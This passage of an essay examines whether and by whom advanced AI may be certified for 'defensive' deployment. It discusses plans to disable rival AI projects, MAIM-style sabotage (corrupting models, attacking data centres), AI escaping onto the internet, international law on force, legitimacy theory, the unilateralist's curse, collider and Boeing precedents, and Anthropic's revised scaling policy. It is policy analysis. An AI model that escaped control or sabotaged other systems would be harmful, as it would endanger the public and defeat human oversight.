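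None of these objections depends on a fault in the system, so a perfect safety certificate would not answer them. They also expose a flaw in using the break-even at the last moment. If the company's plan makes its rivals more reckless, r₀ rises, and the act looks more justified because of a danger the company helped to create.

Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example if a system escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building AGI unsafely. But he objected to AI developers being the ones to plan for this, because "it matters who does things".

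One commenter replied that people who favour unilateral acts have usually given up on persuading bodies such as the United Nations, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another asked why a leading, safe project couldn't protect people directly, for instance by supplying vaccines or promising to shut down only an AI that was actively trying to harm many people. Such a promise would intrude on others much less than disabling every project in advance. But it works only if the defender can respond in time, and Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

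In June 2022, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, in which many states and companies could each contribute part of the change. His example was an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet that would include devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. He granted that coordinating this would be difficult, but thought it safer than one laboratory acting alone.

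Yudkowsky replied that Critch's version sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter wondered what the network would do if it were based in the United States and the suspected AI were in China or Russia.

Yudkowsky was right that a network built by a hundred countries is no gentler to the one that refuses. But Critch's process would need less force, because each participating government would have consented to the devices in its country, and no company would have to prepare an attack in secret. They disagree mainly about whether governments can be persuaded in time. The American shutdown of 2026 is some evidence that an alarmed government will act quickly against a leading developer, but weaker evidence about whether rival governments would let one another interfere with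 their own projects.

### Force against another state's project

If a government adopted the plan, the law of war would apply. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with a few exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", as quoted in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). A state that invokes Article 51 bears the burden of justifying its action to the Security Council, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

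Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before it is attacked. The classic test comes from the *Caroline*, a steamboat that carried volunteers and supplies to rebels in Upper Canada. In December 1837 Canadian militiamen crossed the American border, drove off the crew and set the boat on fire. When Britain claimed self-defence, the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that the need must be "instant, overwhelming", leaving "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

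The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, cited by Middle East Eye, distinguishes three positions on when the law now allows a state to use force in self-defence. The most permissive allows force to prevent a future threat, a narrower one requires an imminent attack, and the strictest requires an attack that has already begun. The International Court of Justice has never formally ruled on anticipatory self-defence, according to the Law Gazette, though it has repeatedly held that self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Governments also disagree, and South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, maintains that international law does not permit anticipatory self-defence, according to the Mail & Guardian.

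The closest precedent for an attack on an AI project is probably an attack on a nuclear programme that has not yet produced a weapon. In 1981 the Security Council condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. In June 2025 Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear facilities, and both claimed self-defence in letters to the UN. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) rejects that claim. *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, also argues that the strikes were not lawful self-defence. Another Lieber Institute article, *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, argues that Israel was responding lawfully to an imminent attack.

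An AI project is a harder case for the attacker. According to Middle East Eye's account of the law, an attack is imminent only if there is clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and a narrow window for stopping it. A developer about to lose control of its system may not intend to attack anybody, so under this definition even an extreme and immediate danger of an accident would not count as an imminent attack. The attacker could then justify its strike only as preventive, and most scholars treat preventive war as aggression. Its most promising argument might be that it had reached the "last window" for action, an idea Federica D'Alessandra discusses in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*. To make that argument, the attacker would have to know that a particular training run was the last point at which anybody could intervene.

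A safety certificate might support a claim that an attack was proportionate, by showing that the system would disable a data centre without cutting power to a nearby hospital. It could not show that the attack was necessary, because that depends on the target and on what else the attacker could have done. Similarly, a passage in the legal journal *Justice* says that the state itself has to decide whether the occasion for self-defence has arisen, but that an impartial body ought to decide whether the state's action was legal.

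Force can also make the threat harder to measure. Opinio Juris reports that the 2025 strikes cut off inspectors' access, so they could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. After an attack on an AI laboratory, copies of its model and many of its staff might move somewhere less visible, and the attacker would know less about r₀ than before.

A treaty could create a clearer permission. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a draft treaty. Its *Article XII* would let members sabotage, seize or destroy the means of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Members would need credible evidence and would have to try measures such as sanctions first, except in emergencies. They would also have to explain their action publicly and submit it to review, and other members would promise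 not to retaliate. The article sets no safety test for any AI system used in the attack, so permission to attack would not certify that system as safe. It also covers projects in states that never joined the treaty and so never agreed to its terms, including the promise not to retaliate.

### How rivals might respond to the certificate

Karnofsky's deployment problem is one that an AI developer faces. A state that expects a rival to deploy advanced AI within a year or two faces the opposite problem, called the "rival AI deployment problem". It can accept the deployment, seek an agreement before it happens, or threaten coercion.

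States have acquiesced to rivals before. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Britain gave way to the United States as the leading world power. If the rival trusted the certificate, it might fear an accident less and acquiesce more easily.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to choose coercion. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage any project that could dominate them, no state can expect to complete one. The sabotage might start with espionage and move to covert interference, such as corrupting a model or making its chips fail more often. If that failed, a state could openly attack data centres and power plants, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles.

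On this theory, even a trusted certificate gives rival states little reassurance. A state with a powerful AI system endangers them if it loses control of the system, but also if it keeps control and can do as it likes to them. The certificate addresses the first danger but confirms the second. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia, for instance, would take no comfort from American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

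The theory also means that a developer can provoke its rivals without touching their property. If it moved its data centres deep underground, it would be securing only its own systems, but it would also take away its rivals' means of stopping it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such fortification to missile defence, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 because it threatened the balance between them. They recommend a similar understanding for AI.

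Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their essay to answer critics such as Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They argue that sabotaging a bid for dominance is self-defence, because the bid is itself an act of aggression. They compare such sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, whose legality lawyers dispute, and they expect norms to become more accepting of it as governments grasp the danger. They may be right about that, but a prediction about future norms gives no state a legal right to sabotage anybody now.

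Rehman and colleagues also argued that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, a state threatened with sabotage has little to lose by continuing, since the sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state expecting a robust response would continue whatever the consequences. Even if one did, they argue, the threat would lead it to spend more on protection and avoid the riskiest methods, above all handing AI research entirely to AI systems. David Abecassis objected that such automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months to years.

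Jason Ross Arnold worries that states which can't see one another's progress will be surprised by sudden advances. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race itself, and that their proposals for inspections and clear warnings would reduce it. The inspections probably would help, but until states agree to them, a government with poor intelligence about its rivals could mistake a defensive deployment for a bid for dominance.

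Even a small chance of that mistake can reverse the decision to deploy. Let q be the chance that a deployment provokes a catastrophic war. The chance that the world escapes catastrophe is (1 − p)(1 − r₁)(1 − q). For the system that passed the better test, with p at 2.2% and r₁ at 6%, deployment lowers total risk only if q is below about 2.1%. A safety case for the system would not normally include an estimate of q, because q depends on how foreign governments interpret the deployment.

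An agreement before deployment could reduce q, but it would have to cover more than safety. Most governments would probably accept a rule against deploying misaligned AI, and a certificate could help show compliance if rivals could examine the evidence behind it. Governments would find it harder to agree on what the system may do. Few would object to medical research. Preventing catastrophes, though it sounds just as benign, could involve surveillance of other countries and interference with their projects, so the defensive purpose might be one of the hardest points to negotiate.

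The parties would also need a way to check that each was keeping its promises, such as monitoring data centres and the chips inside them. One option is to adapt the locks used on nuclear weapons, which stop anyone from arming them without a code. Each state could control a lock on certain uses of the other's computers, letting it block a deployment it distrusted without having to attack it.

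## What would make a judgment made on everyone's behalf legitimate?

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others have reason to accept. It differs from both the power to make the decision and people's belief in that right. A government that could lock another state's computers would have the power to block a deployment, but not necessarily the right to. Someone with the power to approve a deployment may also lack the right to do so. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does.

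An institution can be seen as legitimate without being legitimate, or the reverse. A developer with a billion satisfied customers might have their trust but no right to risk their lives. A careful international panel might have a good claim to decide even if most people distrusted it. Perceived legitimacy still matters a great deal in practice, because foreign governments would react partly to what they believed about the certifier, and in the earlier example a 2.1% chance of provoking a war was enough to cancel the benefit of deploying. But good publicity can make a certifier seem legitimate, so perceived legitimacy can't settle who ought to decide.

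It also matters what kind of authority a certifier claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act. A doctor has theoretical authority: she may know better than anyone whether an operation is safe, but the patient decides whether to have it. A certifier that only reports on a system has the same kind of authority. If its verdict also determines whether the system runs, the certifier is claiming practical authority over everyone who has to live with the result, which could be billions of people.

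### Would people do better by following the certifier?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Problem of Authority* that subjecting one person's will to another's can be justified only if the authority serves the people it directs. Normally, somebody has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working things out for yourself. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out two further conditions. The authority must base its directives on those same reasons, and acting rightly in the matter at hand must be more important than deciding for yourself.

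In the running example, relying on the better test cut total risk from 10% to 8.0%, so people would face less risk by accepting approvals from a certifier who used it than by refusing them all. Relying on the weaker test raised total risk to 11.9%, so someone who knew nothing about AI and rejected every certificate would face less risk than someone who trusted the experts.

The certifier's authority therefore depends on its error rate, which nobody knows. That is a serious problem if, as Raz wrote in a passage that Kirby quotes, the legitimacy of an authority "must be knowable to its subjects". If so, no certifier yet has authority over systems with wide access to other people's networks. Kirby finds other passages in Raz's work that count against this condition, and Placani (2021) doubts that people could feasibly satisfy it. But even without the condition, a certifier that can't show it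 does better than blanket refusal has given nobody a reason to follow its decisions.

Even a certifier that could show this might lack the right to decide. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's main condition is inadequate as a test of legitimacy for political authorities. An example that the philosopher A. John Simmons used against a related theory helps explain why. If one state seizes part of another and then governs it justly, most people still think the seizure was wrong. A developer with the best safety tests would be in a similar position if it took it upon itself to decide for everyone. The decision is also partly a value judgment, and a certifier has no special knowledge of how other people should weigh a catastrophe it permits against one it fails to prevent.

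### A say for everyone at risk

Another approach starts from the people who would bear the harm. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace this idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all must have the approval of all. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle a very demanding form in 2007. He restates it in *Democratically Binding* (2011), saying that a decision should include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda.

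Goodin's version gives a vote to everyone whom a possible decision could affect. Suppose a council has to choose which of two villages to build a road through. If only the people whom the actual decision affected could vote, nobody would know who the voters were until the vote was over. But almost any money or time could have gone to almost anyone, so Goodin's version soon includes nearly everyone. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, quotes his conclusion that we should in principle give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

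That seems much less absurd for a defensive deployment than for a village road. A misaligned system could kill people anywhere, and so could a rival's AI if the developer held back, so even a modest version of the principle would give everybody a claim to some say. Fung and Gray discuss a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Even if every American approved, people abroad who suffered worse storms would have had no say. An AI developer acting with only its own government's permission would be in the billionaire's position. Future generations have a claim too, and Goodin considers appointing guardians to speak for them.

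Nobody could hold such a vote in time. The world has no common electoral roll, Karnofsky's hypothetical developer might have a lead of only six months, and voters could not see evidence that the developer had to keep secret. Goodin grants that a worldwide franchise may be politically impossible. Lagerspetz adds that the principle then gives no guidance about what to do instead. Even if all of humanity can't vote, the citizens of one country shouldn't necessarily vote in their place, because the reasons against the larger vote may also apply to the smaller one. An American referendum would include far more people than a company's board, but still leave out about 96% of those at risk.

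Fung and Gray mention two forms of influence weaker than a vote, which are a right to speak at public hearings and a duty on decision-makers to review the effects on others. A developer or government could introduce both within months. However, a duty to consider people's interests leaves the decision with whoever has the duty, and that may be the developer.

### Consent to a risk nobody can leave

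The strictest standard is consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement however good the odds are, and arguably anyone who exposes others to a risk of death needs their consent too. No certifier has the explicit consent of eight billion people. A developer might argue that people consented tacitly by using its products or by not objecting when it published its plans.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to reject that argument. Simmons holds that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, dissent is easy, and the consequences of dissenting aren't too harmful. David Hume compared citizens who never agreed to be governed to a man who was carried onto a ship. Staying aboard doesn't mean he accepts the captain's authority, because his only alternative is the sea. Most people could at least in theory move to another country, but nobody can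 escape a global catastrophe by moving. In another example, a window washer swings into a boardroom and proposes a meeting. The board's silence doesn't commit it to attend, because he had no standing to ask. A developer that published a deployment plan and waited for objections would be in much the same position.

Unanimous consent can't be a general requirement. Drivers and airlines impose small risks on strangers every day, and requiring everyone's consent would let any one person stop them. Here it would also forbid both deploying the system and holding it back, because people haven't consented to either the action risk or the inaction risk.

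Some philosophers conclude that certain aims, such as preventing violence and disorder, are urgent enough to justify authority without consent. Preventing a global catastrophe seems to qualify. But the urgency of an aim doesn't determine which institution should pursue it. Buchanan and Keohane warn against assuming that an institution has a duty to do something merely because it has the resources and nobody else is doing it. By the same reasoning, a developer doesn't gain the right to decide for the world just because it alone has a system to deploy.

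### Institutions that outsiders can correct

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, which make rules for many countries without being governments. They thought the agreement of states was not enough to make such a body legitimate. Many governments abuse their own citizens and cannot give a body legitimacy they lack themselves, and a weak democracy may agree only because refusing would do it too much harm. They also thought global democracy was unachievable because there is no worldwide political community to practice it.

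Under one proposed standard, a global institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. It should not persistently violate basic human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly improve on, and it should follow its stated procedures and goals. An institution can fall short on one of these criteria and still be legitimate, but its claim to legitimacy is stronger the more fully it meets them.

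Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane also look at how it handles information. They compare a secretive institution to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic examine it. The refusal gives the buyer good reason to walk away, even without finding a fault. A legitimate institution has to justify its most important decisions publicly, and critics must be able to challenge even the terms on which it is held accountable. Accountability alone doesn't make an institution legitimate, because it may be accountable to the wrong people. Their example is the World Bank, which has answered mainly to its largest donors.

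An AI certifier that answered only to the developers who paid it would have the same defect. To meet the standard, a certifier would have to state how much risk it accepted, explain how the evidence showed that the risk was within that limit, and let independent experts challenge the reasoning. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview was candid enough to meet part of this standard, but it gave critics no number to test.

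This standard suits institutions that can learn from their errors. If the World Trade Organization adopts a bad rule, critics can expose the damage and members can change the rule. After a permanent loss of control over AI, reform would come too late, so critics would have to raise their objections before deployment, when secrecy is hardest to lift. Buchanan and Keohane allow some secrecy but put a heavy burden on anyone who wants it. They also concede that a flawed institution may be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. That concession is risky here because a developer that wants to deploy will nearly always believe the alternative is bad enough.

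### How careful developers can make a reckless group

Suppose five careful, well-meaning developers have each built an unsafe system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its own system safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one deploys an unsafe system is therefore 41%, and with twenty developers it would be 88%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models the general problem. Several people judge the same proposal, and each person's estimate of its value is the true value plus a random error. Everyone wants what is best for all, and nobody is biased. If the proposal is moderately harmful, a single person will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The average of many estimates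 tends to be accurate, but the highest estimate decides whether the proposal goes ahead. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that the winner of an auction may similarly have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

The 41% figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent. Developers read the same research, use similar tests and hire one another's staff, so they will often be wrong together. If they were always wrong together, the chance that at least one deployed would fall to 10%, but asking the others for a second opinion would be useless.

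Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The first is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But this is slow, the information may be dangerous or commercially secret, and people often still disagree after they have heard everything.

Alternatively, each person can discount their own optimism. Someone about to act alone should ask what it means that nobody else has acted. In one version of the model, if two people could act, each should do so only if the proposal seems better than neutral by about half the size of a typical error. If four could act, the margin should be a full typical error. This requires no communication, but each person must guess how many others could act. The paper expresses doubt that most people could do this reasoning. A developer with a lot of money at stake would probably find it even harder.

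The remaining remedy is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, since height has nothing to do with optimism. More plausibly, people could obey existing laws, hold a majority vote or act only if they think a majority would approve. In 1974 American microbiologists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them after a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. National law helps less when several countries could act, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

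If all five developers judged every system and a majority had to approve, the chance that any of the five unsafe systems got through would fall from 41% to about 4%, again assuming independent errors. But a vote among developers excludes nearly everyone at risk. It also excludes people who could have built such a system but chose not to because they thought it too dangerous, which biases the vote towards deployment.

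Giving everyone a veto doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes it more likely that a good system will be blocked. If each of five reviewers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good system, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

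Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own proposal: much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably would have disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that unilateral action may have done good in the past only because other pressures to conform were too strong. I would add the simpler reply that Ellsberg's leak couldn't have killed everyone.

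 A history of acts that the world could survive is poor evidence about acts that it might not.

### The atmosphere and the colliders

Small groups of experts have judged dangers to the whole world before. The best-known cases are the first nuclear test and two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

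| | Nuclear test, 1945 | RHIC, 2000 | LHC, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who calculated | Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and colleagues | Four physicists whom the laboratory chose, and three theorists working separately | Five physicists, four of them at CERN |
| Who reviewed | Other members of the secret project | Other physicists, after publication | A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN |
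| Who decided | The project's leaders and the US government | The laboratory and the US Department of Energy | CERN, which 20 European states governed |
| Who knew beforehand | A few insiders | Anyone who read the published reports | Anyone who read the published reports |

In 1942 Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the reaction might then spread around the world. Bethe calculated that the heated air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reached the same conclusion in a fuller report dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic bomb test. But they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

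The Manhattan Project physicists were right that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but hardly anybody outside the project had a chance to check. William Saunders notes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that Congress knew little about the project. Arthur Compton's three-in-a-million limit on the risk may have been sensible, but nobody had asked him to set it for the whole world. The public first learned of it in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him.

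The project had also begun defensively, out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the test went ahead in July. The war with Japan gave the US government another reason to continue, but the original risk of not building a bomb had gone. Anyone authorising a defensive deployment would have to check, just before it starts, whether the danger from rivals still exists.

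At RHIC, the main fear was that collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory's four reviewers included Wit Busza, who led one of the collider's experiments. The reviewers relied mainly on theory, but they and the separate group of theorists also used evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. From such evidence, the theorists calculated that the chance of a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million.

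The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) that this was much less reassuring than it sounded. With six billion people alive, a chance of 2 in 100 million amounts to an expected 120 deaths, and the four reviewers' most cautious bound amounts to 60,000. These were upper limits, and the true risk may have been zero. But Kent calculated that the risk would have to be no higher than about one in a thousand trillion per year to be consistent with ordinary policy on radiation hazards, even without counting future generations. The physicists' expertise in estimating the risk did not qualify them to decide how much was acceptable.

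On Kent's measure, a defensive system with a 2.2% chance of killing everyone alive today would carry about 175 million expected deaths. The comparison with RHIC isn't quite fair, because nobody would have died if the collider had stayed off, whereas a 10% risk from rivals amounts to 800 million expected deaths. The case for a defensive deployment therefore depends heavily on the estimate of rivals' risk, which the collider reviewers didn't need.

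The LHC's reviewers had to answer an objection to the cosmic-ray argument. Anything dangerous created by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while something made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast particles and have survived. The safety report was public, and outside scientists reviewed it. Opponents sued unsuccessfully in Hawaii and Strasbourg. The process was much more open than the one in 1945, although physicists still dominated it and most of the world's governments had no vote.

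Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used the LHC as their test case in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They pointed out that an expert's calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed. If the risk would be one in a thousand given such a flaw, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. "Probing the Improbable" describes the safety report on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) as thorough but not infallible. It recommends seeking several independent arguments, since one flaw is less likely to invalidate all of them.

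Safety cases for AI are much more exposed to this problem. In the running example, p was 2.2% after a pass on the better test. If the argument behind that figure were worthless, p would go back to 10%. A chance of more than about 27% that the argument is worthless would push p above the break-even of 4.3%. Collider physicists had well-tested theories and billions of years of natural experiments. Nobody has anything comparable for a new AI system, so a 27% chance isn't far-fetched.

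### The broadest authority available

Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, drew on the history of the atomic bomb to ask how people in an AI race should make dangerous decisions. His first principle is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. Keeping the national legislature uninformed should require an extremely strong reason. Because the risk is global, people in other countries should take part, and ideally the public should too. At the very least, the decision should involve people without a conflict of interest. He would not rely only on those who have spent years making the system safe, because it is hard to do that work and also think critically about how it might fail.

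The phrase "that circumstances allow" leaves an obvious loophole, since a developer could always say that there was no time or that enemies might learn something. Saunders narrows it by requiring anyone who pleads secrecy to describe a specific threat, based on current intelligence. He also suggests asking about hypothetical cases well in advance, which would also help with the shortage of time. A government could ask its citizens this year how much risk they would accept from a defensive system, even though nobody could ask them to examine the system during a crisis. Their answers would still be hard to use if different countries chose very different limits.

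He also wants overwhelming evidence of net benefit before anyone imposes a significant risk on others. Benefits slightly larger than the harms wouldn't be enough, though a tenfold margin might be. In the running example, deployment removes four percentage points of risk from rivals and adds about two from the system itself. That satisfies the break-even rule but falls far short of a tenfold margin, which would require p to be about 0.4%. A margin that wide would protect people against errors in the estimates, but it would also hold back some systems that would have made the world safer.

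Anyone who proposes to certify a system for defensive deployment should be able to answer these questions:

- Would people face less risk by following this body's verdicts than by refusing every certificate, and could they know that beforehand?
- Does anyone who would gain money or power from an approval control the decision?
- Have the people who would bear the harm, including those abroad, had a say in how much risk is acceptable?
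- Can independent critics see enough of the evidence to challenge a verdict before anybody acts on it, and can anyone penalise the body for a bad one?
- Does a refusal actually stop the developer, or can it go ahead anyway or find a more lenient certifier?
- Can the body reach a careful verdict before the developer's lead runs out?

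## Can the developer certify its own system?

Of all the candidates, the developer is best placed to reach a verdict in time and act on it. If its lead is six months, it can probably decide in time because it already knows the system, while an outside certifier would first have to negotiate access and learn how the system works. The developer can then immediately restrict the system, retrain it or switch it off, and it needs nobody's permission to be more cautious than the law requires.

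Developers have sometimes used that freedom at their own expense. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, off general sale. Its safety policy did not require this, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). An outside body applying a fixed rule might have let the sale go ahead.

A developer's knowledge and speed are good reasons to believe what it says about its system. They give it an expert's authority, like a doctor's, but they don't establish who should decide how much risk other people bear.

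### A yes pays better than a no

A developer that approves its own system can sell it, attract investors with it and use it to build the next one, while refusing approval brings in nothing. The people who decide usually own shares in the company, and the colleagues who advise them may have spent years on the work that led to the system.

The conflict of interest exists even without greed. Some frontier developers were founded on the belief that powerful AI was coming anyway and that careful people should be the ones to build it. Staff who hold that belief can sincerely think that certifying their own system is good for the world, so they will feel little unease when they are wrong. Karnofsky described this bias in 2022, before he worked for a developer.

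Karnofsky later saw the pressure from inside Anthropic, which he joined full-time in January 2025. Under its policy at the time, the company would have had to slow down or pause if a model crossed certain thresholds of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Karnofsky has described enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed them, though he did not think his colleagues had made unreasonable calls. He may be right, but he was under the same pressure, so outsiders need a better source than an employee to judge whether the company resisted it.

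### Boeing and the regulator's work

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers do part of its certification work for decades. It authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. The FAA's reasons are that the company's engineers know the aircraft best and that the regulator has too few experts of its own. An AI developer would give the same reasons for certifying its own system.

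Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, when Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient rival. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, so it had a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. During development, its engineers let MCAS move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6, and key FAA officials did not understand how much the system had changed.

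Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

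The FAA didn't do much better once it had evidence. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the American approval when they first admitted the aircraft. This time the European agency carried out its own review and let the MAX return in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

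Delegation doesn't always fail this way. Flying became very safe while manufacturers were doing much of the checking. But delegation works only if the regulator still knows enough to notice what the manufacturer has left out. Boeing's employees had a regulator they were supposed to inform, while a developer that certifies its own AI system has no regulator above it.

Foreign governments could also protect themselves from the MAX by closing their airspace to it, since an aircraft has to enter a country's airspace before it can crash there. A government can't do much about a misaligned AI system in a foreign data centre, short of the measures discussed earlier. Regulators were also able to ground the MAX after two crashes, whereas nobody would be able to act after the first global catastrophe caused by an AI system.

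### How one developer rewrote its exception

With no regulator to satisfy, developers have written their own rules. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build powerful models outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom".

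The policy's emergency exception came close to a rule for defensive deployment. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its limits if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. The exception would apply only if AI was helpful in the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities and would make its case to the public as far as possible.

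Consultation is weaker than consent because Anthropic could have heard the officials' objections and gone ahead anyway. It also did not specify which governments it would consult. Even so, people outside the company would have heard the argument and had a chance to object.

The next major version replaced this exception with a much wider one. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary comparing the old and new texts, quotes the new exception. The fullest statement is in the May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding only a small amount of risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to invest significantly in persuading the US government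 to regulate.

The other developer could now be an ordinary competitor rather than a clearly bad actor, and the catastrophe did not have to be imminent. Anthropic no longer had to consult a government before acting, though it would lobby one. Its AI also no longer had to help in the defence, which may be the most important difference because it changed the kind of argument Anthropic had to make.

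Under the break-even formula, a defensive deployment is justified only if it lowers the risk from rivals from r₀ to a smaller r₁. If the new system leaves that risk at 10%, the break-even is zero. A system with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe then fails the test, because it raises the total risk from 10% to 11.8%. A developer could still approve it using marginal risk analysis, the argument that a system adds little given the risk that others already pose, since 1.8 percentage points may look small beside ten.

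Every developer can make the same argument about the others. Suppose six developers each have a system with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each faces a 9.6% risk from the other five and would add only 1.8 percentage points by deploying its own. If all six deploy, the total risk is 11.4%, even though each can truthfully say it added very little.

### The promise to pause

Version 3 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, GovAI researchers writing in a personal capacity, explain that Anthropic stopped implying it would pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptable. Anthropic turned several of its strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, saying it couldn't commit to following them alone. It kept the safeguards it already had.

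Williams and Freund point out that this changed Anthropic's starting point from a high standard that it might lower if competitors were careless to a lower one that it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. In a clarification that April, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which had always been true and is true of every company.

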